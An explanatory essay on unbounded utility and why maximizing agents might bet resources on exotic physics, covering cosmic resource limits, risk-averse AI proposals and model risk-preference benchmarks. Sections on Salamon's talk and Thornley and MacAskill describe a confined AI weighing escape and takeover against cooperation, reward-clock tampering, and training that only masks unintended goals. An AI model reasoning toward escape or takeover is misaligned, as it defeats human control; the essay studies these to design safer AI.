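# Unbounded utility and the incentive to research exotic physics for astronomical payoffs

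## What an unbounded maximizer wants, and how much the known universe can supply

In decision theory, an agent has unbounded utility if, for any level of utility, some possible outcome would give it more. Such an agent can always gain from more resources. Known physics offers only a finite amount, but it may be wrong or incomplete. Even a tiny chance that unknown physics offers vastly more, multiplied by the size of the payoff, can exceed everything the agent could get by ordinary means. Research into exotic physics then looks like a better use of resources than almost anything else. Exotic physics here means effects that current theory excludes, leaves open or makes extremely improbable, and that would greatly enlarge what an agent can do.

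The reasoning applies to any agent that values a count with no ceiling, whether it is a machine that makes paperclips or a donor who counts happy lives.

### Counting paperclips

The standard example of an unbounded maximizer is an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky first described it on a mailing list, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Even with no ill will toward people, it would try to take control of all the matter and energy within reach, because paperclips are made of matter and making them takes energy.

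A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. For this agent, the number can be the count of paperclips. When the agent isn't sure what an action will lead to, it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. An even chance of ten paperclips or none has an expected utility of five, so the agent prefers it to four paperclips for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and lists infinite or unbounded value among the four major challenges to it.

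Utilities have to represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) explains why with an example. Someone might prefer a 1% chance of outcome A to outcome B for certain. Ranking A above B doesn't capture that preference, which requires A to have more than 100 times the utility of B. A very improbable outcome can therefore be preferred to a likelier one if its utility is high enough.

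An agent whose utility equals its number of paperclips, n, has an unbounded utility function. If its utility is instead n / (n + k), where k is some large fixed number, the function is bounded, because utility rises with every paperclip but never reaches 1. Once this second agent has k paperclips, its utility is 1/2, and no number of additional paperclips could double it. Both agents always want more paperclips, but they differ in how much they would risk to get them.

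Unbounded utility is also different from an infinite payoff. Paperclip counts, like whole numbers, have no upper limit, but every count is finite. An infinite payoff is a single outcome with infinite utility. A one-in-a-million chance of it and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it both have infinite expected utility, so the probabilities stop mattering. With finite payoffs they still matter, because if the probability halves, the payoff must double to keep expected utility the same. This makes the case for exotic physics harder to dismiss than it may look, since a critic who refuses to reason with infinities still has to deal with enormous finite payoffs.

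### The known budget

The first limit is distance. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so a light signal that leaves Earth today will catch up with some galaxies and never reach the rest. The farthest it can get, in today's distances, is

distance = c ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the end of time,

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of space at time t relative to its size now. If a(t) grows fast enough, the total is finite however long the signal travels.

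*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the radius of the affectable universe, more commonly called the reachable universe, at 16.5 billion light years. This region holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can observe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. About three galaxies a year move permanently out of reach, and in roughly 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will remain reachable.

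Sandberg and Manheim give a smaller radius, 14.5 billion light years. Ord's figure fits better with the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), which, like Ord, places the boundary at a redshift (a measure of how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light) of about 1.8. Using the smaller radius reduces the volume by about a third, which hardly matters for numbers this large.

Ord estimates the total mass and energy inside the boundary at around 10⁵³ kilograms, or 10⁷⁰ joules. Most of it may be unusable. About 69% is dark energy, the unexplained component that drives the acceleration, and 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which hardly anyone has an idea how to use, or plasma spread very thinly between the galaxies. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Dropping matter into black holes would release 5.7%, if the equipment could be built. The full total is still the safer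 figure here, because it raises the payoff that exotic physics would have to exceed. It would make 10⁵⁶ paperclips at a gram each, which is the upper limit under current physics.

An agent that values computation or minds also faces limits on information. Sandberg and Manheim start with the Milky Way and its surroundings, about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms. They multiply a physical ceiling of 10⁶⁶ bits per cubic centimetre by the galaxy's volume of 10⁶⁸ cubic centimetres to get 10¹³⁴ bits of storage. This is far too high, because the galaxy doesn't contain nearly enough energy to fill every cubic centimetre to the ceiling. Their appendix gives a tighter limit, the Bekenstein bound, under which the information in a sphere can't exceed a fixed multiple of its radius times its energy. The bound allows 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits for the Milky Way and 8.3 × 10¹²¹ for the whole reachable universe, so their first estimate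 for the galaxy exceeds even the tighter limit for the reachable universe. Their conclusion still holds, because it requires only that the number be finite. Quantum mechanics also limits processing to about 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule.

Time is also limited, because no process can run after heat death, the far-future state in which no usable energy differences remain. On the account Sandberg and Manheim follow, protons decay and black holes later evaporate, leaving single particles too far apart to affect one another. A patient agent can get more computation from its energy by waiting, because the minimum energy for erasing a bit of information is proportional to temperature (Landauer's principle) and the universe is cooling. Ord notes that the cooling stops after about 1.4 trillion years, when the temperature reaches a floor near 10⁻³⁰ kelvin set by faint radiation from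 the boundary of the reachable universe. At that temperature, the full 10⁷⁰ joules would allow roughly 10¹²³ erasures. Freeman Dyson's scheme for computing forever on a finite store of energy would not work, because it needs a universe that never stops cooling.

Sandberg and Manheim also consider how fast an agent could collect its budget. Nothing travels faster than light, so the radius of the region an agent controls grows at most in proportion to time, and the matter inside grows at most with the cube of time. Growth at a constant percentage rate eventually exceeds any cubic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years. For comparison, they imagine the entire mass of the galaxy immediately turned into people who each produce a million dollars of value a year for those 100,000 years. That would be a return of about 0.08% a year on what humanity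 can invest today.

They conclude from this that value has an upper limit. Accessible matter has a finite number of possible arrangements, so the best is only finitely many steps better than the worst. The paperclip agent's utility function is still unbounded, and the number of paperclips it can get is limited only if the physics is right.

### If the physics is wrong

Astronomers are actively debating one part of this budget, the distance limit. It depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. If dark energy is constant, w is exactly −1. The reachable universe stays finite as long as w stays below −1/3. Above that, the expansion stops accelerating and a light signal would eventually reach any galaxy. Sandberg and Manheim cite a measured value of −0.98 ± 0.06.

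Since then, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, has found signs that dark energy is weakening. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that cosmologists disagree sharply about this. Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh is "very convinced". George Efstathiou of Cambridge notes that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong.

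The latest analyses leave room for doubt that dark energy is changing. In *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) combine the DESI data with the afterglow of the Big Bang and find that changing dark energy fits better than a constant at 2.7 sigma, which noise alone would produce about once in 140 tries. Adding supernovae raises the preference to 3.2 sigma, but physicists usually want 5 before claiming a discovery. The result also depends on which supernovae are used. In *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of data from the South Pole Telescope, the preference is below 3 sigma with two of the three supernova samples.

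Even if the weakening is real, the agent doesn't automatically get more paperclips. The distance limit goes away only if w rises past −1/3 and stays there, and Schilling mentions that gravity could instead take over and collapse the universe, which would leave less time than before. Even if the limit did go away, Ord points out that by the time an expedition reached most of the extra galaxies, their matter would probably have decayed into stray particles that take more energy to gather than they yield. In a large enough universe, other civilisations would be expanding too, so each might end up with a finite share. Ord also mentions a much stranger possibility in passing. Dark energy doesn't thin out as space expands, so its total keeps growing, and anyone who learned to extract usable energy from it would have a supply that grows without bound. Nobody knows how to do this, but it is a good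 example of what the agent would be looking for.

Sandberg and Manheim consider the objection that some undiscovered loophole might allow unlimited matter, energy or computation. They acknowledge that they can't refute it, but give two reasons for doubt. First, new theories mostly refine old ones (Einstein explained gravity further without abolishing it), so the fact that physics will change is no reason to expect unlimited resources. Second, past revolutions in physics have tended to add limits. Relativity rules out motions that Newton's mechanics allowed, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can know or manipulate at small scales.

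These are decent reasons for assigning a low probability, but not zero, and Sandberg and Manheim accept a very small probability that the laws of physics allow infinities. That concession greatly weakens their case, because under ordinary expected utility any chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite one. Part of their reply is that an agent needn't be neutral about risk. A person might turn down a 60% chance of $200 in favour of a sure $100, yet accept the gamble if similar ones will keep coming, since wins and losses then even out. Which laws of physics hold is a single question, so a bet on it can't be repeated to even out the risk. This reply works reasonably well for a person who is wondering whether to follow expected values. It doesn't apply to the paperclip agent, whose utility is the number of paperclips and which takes a favourable gamble even if it will only ever see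 one.

They also reply by setting a minimum for probabilities. They argue that a probability is meaningless for decisions if it is so low that no evidence the universe could contain would convince the agent that the outcome had happened. But they cap the strength of evidence at the number of quantum states of the visible universe, about e^(10¹²³), which makes the minimum one over that number. A probability of 10⁻²⁰, or even 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, is far above it.

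### The argument in five steps

With the budget in hand, the argument for research goes like this. "Credence" means degree of belief, stated as a probability.

1. The known budget is finite: 10⁵⁶ paperclips on the most generous count. Schemes for outlasting heat death test this premise, since they would draw endless computation from a finite store of energy.
2. The agent wants more than the known budget. The search for ever larger payoffs tests how far this goes, and whether any discovery would ever be enough.
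3. Some credence goes to physics that offers more. Proposals for making new universes in a laboratory test whether one particular piece of exotic physics deserves any, and whether the maker would gain from it. A research council that ignores very unlikely payoffs tests whether an agent may treat such a credence as zero.
4. That credence times the payoff exceeds the known budget. A donor's choice between bednets and research on endless computation tests this by way of fanaticism, the view that a big enough finite prize can outweigh any sure finite good at any probability above zero. A learner whose expected values do not exist tests whether the multiplying and adding gives an answer at all.
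5. So the research is worth funding. An AI that bets its resources on physics experiments tests this step, from a favourable product to an actual budget.

The calculation behind the last two steps is short. Let C be what the research costs, in paperclips the agent gives up. Let V be the extra paperclips if it succeeds, and p the probability of success that the spending buys. The research is worth its cost when

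p × V > C.

Say the research has a probability p of 10⁻²⁰ of succeeding, and success would yield V = 10⁸⁰ paperclips. The expected yield is 10⁶⁰ paperclips, ten thousand times what the known universe could supply. The agent would give up the Milky Way for this experiment, and everything else too if the experiment needed it and could still succeed with nothing left over. If a version that used only one star had nearly the same p, though, the agent might well choose that one and keep the rest. The inequality shows only that the research beats making paperclips, not that putting more resources into it is always better.

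The argument also assumes that p is independent of V, but p may depend on V. An unbounded agent can always imagine a larger V, but physics that allows 10⁹⁰ paperclips may be less likely than physics that allows 10⁸⁰. If p falls by more than a factor of ten for each tenfold increase in V, larger prizes add less and less to the expected value, and the fourth step can fail. If p falls more slowly than that, larger prizes add more and more, and there is no largest prize.

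The bounded agent, with k set at 10⁵⁶, would refuse the same offer. Its utility is one half when it holds the whole known budget, so no prize can add more than another half, and a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a prize adds at most 5 × 10⁻²¹ to its expected utility. Giving up the Milky Way would lower its utility by more than a billion times that amount. But it would still give up to about 2 × 10³⁶ paperclips, the mass of a thousand suns, for the experiment.

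## An AI that bets its resources on physics experiments

The last step of the argument goes from a favourable product to an actual allocation of resources. The simplest agent to apply it to is an AI that controls a whole universe. Anna Salamon described such an AI in a ten-minute conference talk in 2011, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) She presented joint work with Carl Shulman, who did most of it. Both were then on the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

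They mainly asked when an AI with alien goals would trade with people instead of fighting them. Salamon starts with a young AI that its makers keep confined. If it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it is certain to get a modest reward. Its choice depends on how much more it values the universe than the reward. It would try to escape if the universe were worth a thousand times as much to it as the reward, but would cooperate if the universe were worth only 10% more.

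### Copies of a genome

To find out which attitude would be common, Salamon compares AIs that want different amounts of the same thing. Each AI's utility is the number of copies of some genome in the universe, up to a cap of n.

If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the cap. The AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe, because the rest of the universe is useless to it.

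If n is as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI prefers the 10% chance. It values the whole a trillion times as much as the trillionth, so a 10% chance of the whole is worth 100 billion times as much to it as the trillionth.

If n is far larger than that, the AI can't get near its cap even with the whole universe, so it looks for a way to get more. Salamon supposes that it assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to strange physics, such as a wormhole, that would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies. The expected number of copies is then 10¹⁸⁰, whereas the full mass of the reachable universe would make only 10⁶⁸ copies at a picogram each. So the AI "gambles all of its possibilities, Pascal's-Wager style", on physics, although the payoff is finite, unlike the eternal life in Pascal's wager.

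This AI has bounded utility, but the cap is too high to prevent the bet. The known universe can supply 10⁶⁸ copies. With a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success, staking everything on physics can raise expected utility only if the cap is more than 10²⁰ times that number, or 10⁸⁸ copies. An AI with a cap between 10⁶⁸ and 10⁸⁸ would want the entire known universe but wouldn't stake all of it on physics.

Shulman argues in the abstract for the talk *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that very different utility functions lead to risk aversion in resources, "save for a narrow class of exceptions". Being risk-averse in resources means valuing each further unit less than the one before. The abstract doesn't list the exceptions, but the AIs with caps in that middle range are presumably among them, because they would take the 10% chance of everything. The range spans twenty orders of magnitude, which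 isn't obviously narrow, and it widens as exotic physics becomes less likely, because the physics bet then attracts only AIs with higher caps.

*Short story: An AGI's Repugnant Physics Experiment*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI with much better values making the same bet. People create a "somewhat aligned" AI whose utility function is complex and roughly utilitarian, meaning that it tries to maximize welfare. The AI makes itself more intelligent and notices some odd edge cases in physics. There seems to be a slim chance of expanding far past the known universe, but the payoff could be enormous. The AI then spends all the available resources in the universe on improving its model of fundamental physics, which presumably leaves nothing for anyone whose welfare it values.

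In both the talk and the story, the AI stakes everything, but neither explains why it should. The right choice depends on how much using the last galaxy's resources would raise the chance of success.

### How much of the universe research would take

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the known universe yields 1 unit of value if the agent spends all of it on production, but the agent spends a fraction r on research instead. There is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that a jackpot of 10¹⁰⁰ units exists, and if it does, the agent finds it with probability 1 − e^(−r/k), where k = 0.001. Spending the first 0.1% of the universe on research therefore gives a 63% chance of finding the jackpot if it exists, and each further 0.1% cuts the remaining chance of missing it by 63%.

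The expected value is

(1 − r) + 10⁸⁰ × (1 − e^(−r/k)).

The agent should keep adding to research until the next bit gains no more than it costs in lost production. That happens when

(10⁸⁰ / k) × e^(−r/k) = 1, so r = k ln(10⁸³) ≈ 0.19.

The agent spends 19% of the universe's resources on physics research and uses the other 81% as it would have anyway. It stops at 19% because the chance of having missed an existing jackpot is by then only 10⁻⁸³. More research would add little, even though the jackpot, weighted by its tiny probability, is worth 10⁸⁰ times as much as the known universe.

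The best r depends only weakly on the probability that the jackpot exists. If that probability falls from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰, the best r falls only to about 0.15, which frees less than 5% of the universe for other uses. The scale k matters much more. If the decisive experiments needed around 10⁻²⁰ of the universe instead of a thousandth, the agent would spend the mass of roughly 100,000 suns on them, a tiny fraction of the universe.

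If the law of discovery is instead the slower 1 − 1/(1 + r/k), the agent spends everything. The two laws give almost the same chance of success for very small amounts of spending, but the slower one flattens out much more gradually. After the agent has spent the whole universe, it still has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having missed an existing jackpot, and a thousandth of 10⁸⁰ is enough to justify spending more. Given more universes, it would use up about 3 × 10³⁸ of them before stopping.

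Whether the agent bets 19% of its resources or all of them depends on how fast the chance of missing the jackpot shrinks, which depends on whether the agent knows how hard the search is. The fast law fits a search with a known success rate, like rolling a die until a six comes up. The slow law fits a search of unknown difficulty. Averaging the fast law over many possible success rates, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the rate rises, gives exactly the slow law. Each failure is then evidence that the jackpot, if it exists, is harder to find than the agent thought, so further spending still has a fair chance of finding it.

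The slow law looks more realistic, because nobody knows how hard undiscovered physics is to find. Even if the agent gives the slow law a credence of only 10⁻⁷⁰ and the fast law all the rest, it puts everything into research, because the last galaxy is still worth about ten million times more there than in production. The 19% budget requires an almost impossible degree of confidence about how the research will go.

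These extremes come from the size of the jackpot. If its expected value were 10 units instead of 10⁸⁰, the agent would use just under 1% of the universe under the fast law and about 10% under the slow one. With a jackpot as large as the model's, it seems such an agent really would act as it does at the end of the story, at least until its results gave it a reason to stop.

### Half the universe for certain

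From the physics bet, Salamon draws the hopeful conclusion that an AI that cares only about experiments might still be quite risk-averse. She points out that the ability to do experiments isn't linear in the amount of the universe one has. If offered a choice between a coin flip for the whole universe and half of it for certain, such an AI may well take the half.

The model bears this out under both laws. With the slow law, half the universe gives a 99.8% chance of finding an existing jackpot and the whole universe gives 99.9%. A coin flip for the whole universe cuts the second figure to just under 50%. The AI would accept far less than half to avoid the coin flip:

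| | Fast law | Slow law |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the universe the AI spends on research | 19% | 100% |
| Sure share worth as much as a coin flip for everything | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Sure share worth as much as an 80% chance of everything | 0.16% | 0.4% |
| Chance of winning everything that is worth as much as a sure half | all but 5 × 10⁻⁸¹ short of certainty | 99.9% |

So the same AI will put everything it owns into a physics project that will almost certainly fail, yet it won't risk a conflict that it has an 80% chance of winning if people credibly offer it half a percent of the universe. This is convenient for people, because they keep nearly everything while the AI can still run its experiments.

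The conclusion that such an AI would be risk-averse depends on research having diminishing returns, not just non-linear ones. Suppose the decisive experiment takes 60% of the universe and nothing smaller works. Half the universe is then worthless for research, while a coin flip for all of it gives a 50% chance of doing the experiment, so the AI fights rather than settling for half. Salamon says only that such an AI "may well" be risk-averse, which seems right, since diminishing returns are a reasonable guess for most kinds of research but physicists sometimes need one very large machine.

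She also mentions two limits to any deal. People might break their promise, on purpose or because their society collapses, so the "sure" half is not quite certain. The AI also has to be strong enough that people need to bargain with it, but not so strong that it might think it is more likely to win a fight than to see people keep their promise.

People are often risk-averse in this way too. Salamon cites Richard Posner, who asked people to choose between a happy life for certain and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years. Most apparently choose the happy life. Salamon would take the gamble herself, but she suspects that almost anyone would refuse if the chance were 1 in 10²⁰, the chance her AI accepts.

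A last example in the talk shows that an AI can have a reason to research exotic physics without wanting a large amount of anything. An AI that cared only about its reward in the next second would never plan an escape, because escaping takes longer than that. But if it measured the second by a clock, it might tamper with the clock. If its designers gave it a more robust idea of time, it might spend all its effort inventing a time machine to get back to the moment when the reward counted most.

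### AIs that would turn the bet down

Salamon and Shulman hoped that many AIs would turn out risk-averse without anyone arranging it. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman 2010) had also suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill 2026) develops this into a detailed proposal for AI companies to train their systems to be risk-averse in resources, as a second line of defence in case an AI ends up with goals that its developers didn't intend.

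The utility function they recommend is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and a sets how risk-averse it is. In their main example a is 0.01. Utility then climbs quickly, is within 2% of its ceiling at $400, and never goes above 1.

Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of winning unlimited wealth by rebelling, and gets nothing if it fails. Rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5 at most. Suppose it also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It cooperates if

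0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

and $394 is enough. As a steady income that is about ten cents a day. An AI that valued resources linearly would hold out for more than half the universe even if it trusted the offer completely.

The same formula disposes of the physics bet. A chance p of unlimited resources is worth the same to this AI as a sure payment of

x = −ln(1 − p) / a, or roughly p / a when p is small.

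For p = 10⁻²⁰ that comes to 10⁻¹⁸ dollars. The amount is the same whether the jackpot is 10¹⁰⁰ units or 10²⁰⁰, and however rich the AI already is. The AI would pay a dollar only if the chance of unlimited resources were at least about 1%. Thornley and MacAskill also discuss a version with a = 0.000001, which is close to risk-neutral for gambles of around $1,000. Even that AI would pay only 10⁻¹⁴ dollars for the 10⁻²⁰ chance.

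Both this AI and the genome copier have a ceiling on their utility. The difference is that this one gets close to its ceiling at a few hundred dollars and the genome copier doesn't get there with a universe. (Whether a bounded utility function is a sensible thing for anyone to have comes up again with the donor's choice.)

The AI could still research exotic physics if someone paid it to. Thornley and MacAskill compare risk-averse AIs to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but take more risk with the fund's because their bonuses reward it. An employer with unbounded utility could hire such AIs to work on any long shot, and the employer's attitude to risk would determine the budget.

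The function also has a serious gap below zero. It has a ceiling but no floor, so utility falls faster and faster as losses grow. In one of their examples, an AI values the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, with a at 0.01. It gives up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. By the same formula, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of about 4,600 red paperclips would also outweigh any number of blue ones. This AI would have no interest in exotic physics for a tiny chance of a wonderful discovery, but it might give up almost anything to rule out a tiny chance of a horrible one. An AI that cared only about its own wealth, and couldn't go into debt, would escape this problem because its wealth could never fall below zero.

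Thornley and MacAskill reply that a risk-averse AI cares nearly as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it, so it would usually prefer a likely payment that it can spend on softening one to an unlikely takeover that would prevent one. They concede that this doesn't cover every case. An AI that valued only human welfare might refuse a worthwhile instruction because of a tiny risk of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to guard against something worse. So they advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, which is roughly the goal of the AI in the short story.

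The consistency of such preferences counts against the worry that a clever AI would reason its way out of them. Choosing a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe looks foolish, and Thornley and MacAskill agree that it seems unwise. But the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody can lead the AI through a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave it poorer. Repeating the gambles wouldn't change the AI's preferences either, though it would change those of the person in Sandberg and Manheim's example. If an AI with this utility function dislikes each of several independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole set.

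The proposal also fails for an AI that is nearly certain it could take over, because people can't make it even more confident that they will keep their promise. Thornley and MacAskill hope that weaker AIs will come first, and that people can pay them to help make later ones safe.

### Can anyone train this in?

Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic that AIs can be trained to have this kind of risk aversion. Trainers can reward it accurately, because they can calculate which gamble the AI should choose without knowing what else it owns or expects to earn. The target is broad, since an AI that wants paperclips is tolerable if it is sufficiently risk-averse about them. It is also simple, and an AI may learn it early in training, before it can fake good behaviour. They mention an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose cautiously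 between gambles.

Their main doubt is whether an AI that is cautious with small sums would stay cautious with enormous ones. A company could train an AI on prizes under $1,000 and test it on prizes of up to $100,000, but can't safely test it on a real chance to take over the world. A real loophole in physics would be at least as different from anything in its training.

It also matters whether training changes the AI's values or its beliefs. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and training makes it cautious about money. Thornley and MacAskill think the most likely explanation would be that it no longer values paperclips linearly. But training might instead give it the false belief that large sums of money buy few extra paperclips. It would then pass every test with dollars while still wanting unlimited paperclips, and it could be as drawn as ever to a new kind of physics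 that bypassed money. They consider this less likely, because an AI with false beliefs about what resources can do would perform badly at other tasks. That is a fair point about ordinary resources, but training gives an AI little practice with exotic physics such as wormholes.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence on how well the training works. The researchers wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula with a at 0.01, and trained four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they always had the description in front of them. Both models from Google's Gemma family learned to choose about as cautiously as copies that were given the description. The two from Alibaba's Qwen family improved much less on the standard questions. But when the researchers changed the format of the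 questions, the best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the standard questions.

The side effects were mixed. The largest Gemma model became too timid and turned down bets that the formula favours. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. This was unintended, but Salamon had suggested short-sightedness as another way to keep an AI from planning an escape.

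Dhoot and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which caution learned at low stakes carried over partly to astronomically high ones. But high stakes don't necessarily involve tiny probabilities. A sample question from this line of work offers a choice between a 78% chance of $890,000 and an 86% chance of $28,000, with a loss of $70,000 if the bet fails. An AI could answer every such question correctly and still mishandle a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a new universe.

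### How current AI systems choose

Companies haven't generally trained their models to follow Thornley and MacAskill's formula, and on simple gambles many of the newest models look like linear maximisers. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller certain amount, and measured the certain amount at which each model switched. For OpenAI's full-size models, that amount rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which their method counts as risk-neutral. Newer models more often calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher, whether the prize is money or computer chips. Many seem to treat the amount of a good as its utility, as the paperclip agent does.

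Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is an exception because it is more cautious and its answers depend more on context. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refuses to choose at all. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't inevitably make a model risk-neutral. They tested only even odds, and they say researchers still need to study tiny chances of extreme payoffs.

A different task gave a different result. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and how much that return varies, and all twelve were risk-averse. The difference could arise because the models had to answer with a single token (a unit of text such as a word or letter), which left no room to calculate, or because investment advice usually recommends caution. The strength of a model's preference also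 changed when an option moved to another place on the list or a clearly worse option was added, neither of which should matter to an agent with a fixed utility function. Buchanan and Foster were still able to train one open model quite precisely to a chosen level of risk aversion.

The closest analogue to the physics bet is the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. There are infinitely many possible results, and each adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite. An agent that valued money linearly would pay any price to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At the more random of two settings, 26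 of them gave a finite answer, and the median was $10.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers the expected winnings to $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure. The median bid for the full game was $10, so at least a dozen models must have offered more for the shortened one, although it never pays better and sometimes pays much worse. No utility function that increases with money could produce both bids, whether or not it has a ceiling. The models appear to calculate an expected value when the sum has an end and otherwise to fall back on a sensible-sounding number, even though their low bids for the full game look like the ordinary human reluctance to bet on very long odds.

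## Computing in an ever colder universe to outlast heat death

An agent that values computation might not need more energy than it already has. If the energy used per step shrinks fast enough, a finite store can power endlessly many steps, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Freeman Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, worked out how living things could use this to think forever in a universe that keeps getting colder. His scheme challenges the first premise of the argument for exotic physics, that the known budget is finite, and it uses mostly textbook physics. But it depends on how dark energy behaves in the far future, which astronomers have not settled.

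### What it costs to erase a bit

A computation has to use energy only when it destroys information. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), Anders Sandberg gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate destroys information about which pair went in. Flipping a bit destroys no information, because a second flip restores the original value, so in principle it needs no energy.

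Erasure costs energy because of the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy (roughly, disorder or missing information) never falls. A bit that could equally well be 0 or 1 holds k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Resetting the bit to 0 removes that entropy from the memory, so something else has to take it up. If the surroundings take it up as heat at temperature T, the amount of heat is at least T times the entropy. Erasing one bit then costs at least

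E = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, one joule can erase up to 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. In deep space, where the afterglow of the Big Bang keeps the temperature at 2.7 kelvin, it can erase up to 3.9 × 10²² bits. If dark energy is constant, the universe will eventually cool to a minimum of 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, where one joule could erase up to 3.9 × 10⁵² bits.

Sandberg mentions theorems by Charles Bennett and others showing that a program can avoid most of this energy use. It keeps its intermediate results, reads out the answer and then runs backwards to clear its memory. But real hardware makes errors and memory fills up, so a computer that runs for long enough has to erase something.

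### Thinking forever on a few hours of sunlight

Dyson assumes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on its material. A mind could then move from a body of flesh and blood to something that works in extreme cold, such as a cloud of electrically charged dust grains. He also assumes that protons never decay, since otherwise all matter would eventually turn into radiation.

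Dyson's main assumption is a scaling law. He proposes that if a creature were copied exactly, but with every energy in the copy and the temperature of its surroundings reduced by the same factor, the copy would have the same experiences, slowed down by that factor. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible, because a system's energies determine how fast it changes, though he acknowledges that no experiment can test it yet. Under this law, a thought that takes a person one second at 300 kelvin would take a mind at 3 kelvin 100 seconds.

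As a mind cools, its power use falls faster than its speed of thought. Each thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, and the heat that must be released to remove it is proportional to temperature. The number of thoughts per second is also proportional to temperature, so power is proportional to T². A mind at 3 kelvin thinks a hundredth as fast as one at 300 kelvin, using a ten-thousandth of the power and a hundredth of the energy per thought.

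The mind can't keep cooling forever, though, because it has to radiate its waste heat. The maximum rate at which a given number of electrons can radiate heat is proportional to the cube of the temperature. If the mind halves its temperature, it produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate only an eighth as much, so it eventually produces heat faster than it can get rid of it. For a society as complex as present humanity, with the electrons in Earth's biosphere as its radiator, Dyson's formula gives a minimum temperature of about 10⁻²¹ kelvin. A society stuck at that temperature uses constant power, so any finite store of energy runs out.

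Dyson's solution is hibernation, in which the mind is awake only part of the time but radiates heat all the time. If the fraction of time it is awake falls in proportion to its temperature T, its average power use falls as T³, as does the maximum power it can radiate. Its average rate of thought falls as T².

Now let the temperature fall with time as t⁻ᵃ. From the present onwards,

total thought ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵃ dt and total energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵃ dt.

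An integral of this kind, taken over all future time, is finite if the power of t in the denominator is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. The total energy used is therefore finite if a is greater than 1/3, and the total amount of thought is infinite if a is at most 1/2. Any value of a above 1/3 and up to 1/2 allows an infinite amount of thought on a finite store of energy.

Dyson picks a = 3/8. When the universe is 100 million times its present age, the mind's temperature has fallen to a thousandth of what it was, the mind is awake for a thousandth of the time, and it has used 90% of its energy. Each time the universe's age grows by another factor of 100 million, the mind uses 90% of its remaining energy. In each of these periods it does 100 times as much thinking as in the one before, on a tenth of the energy.

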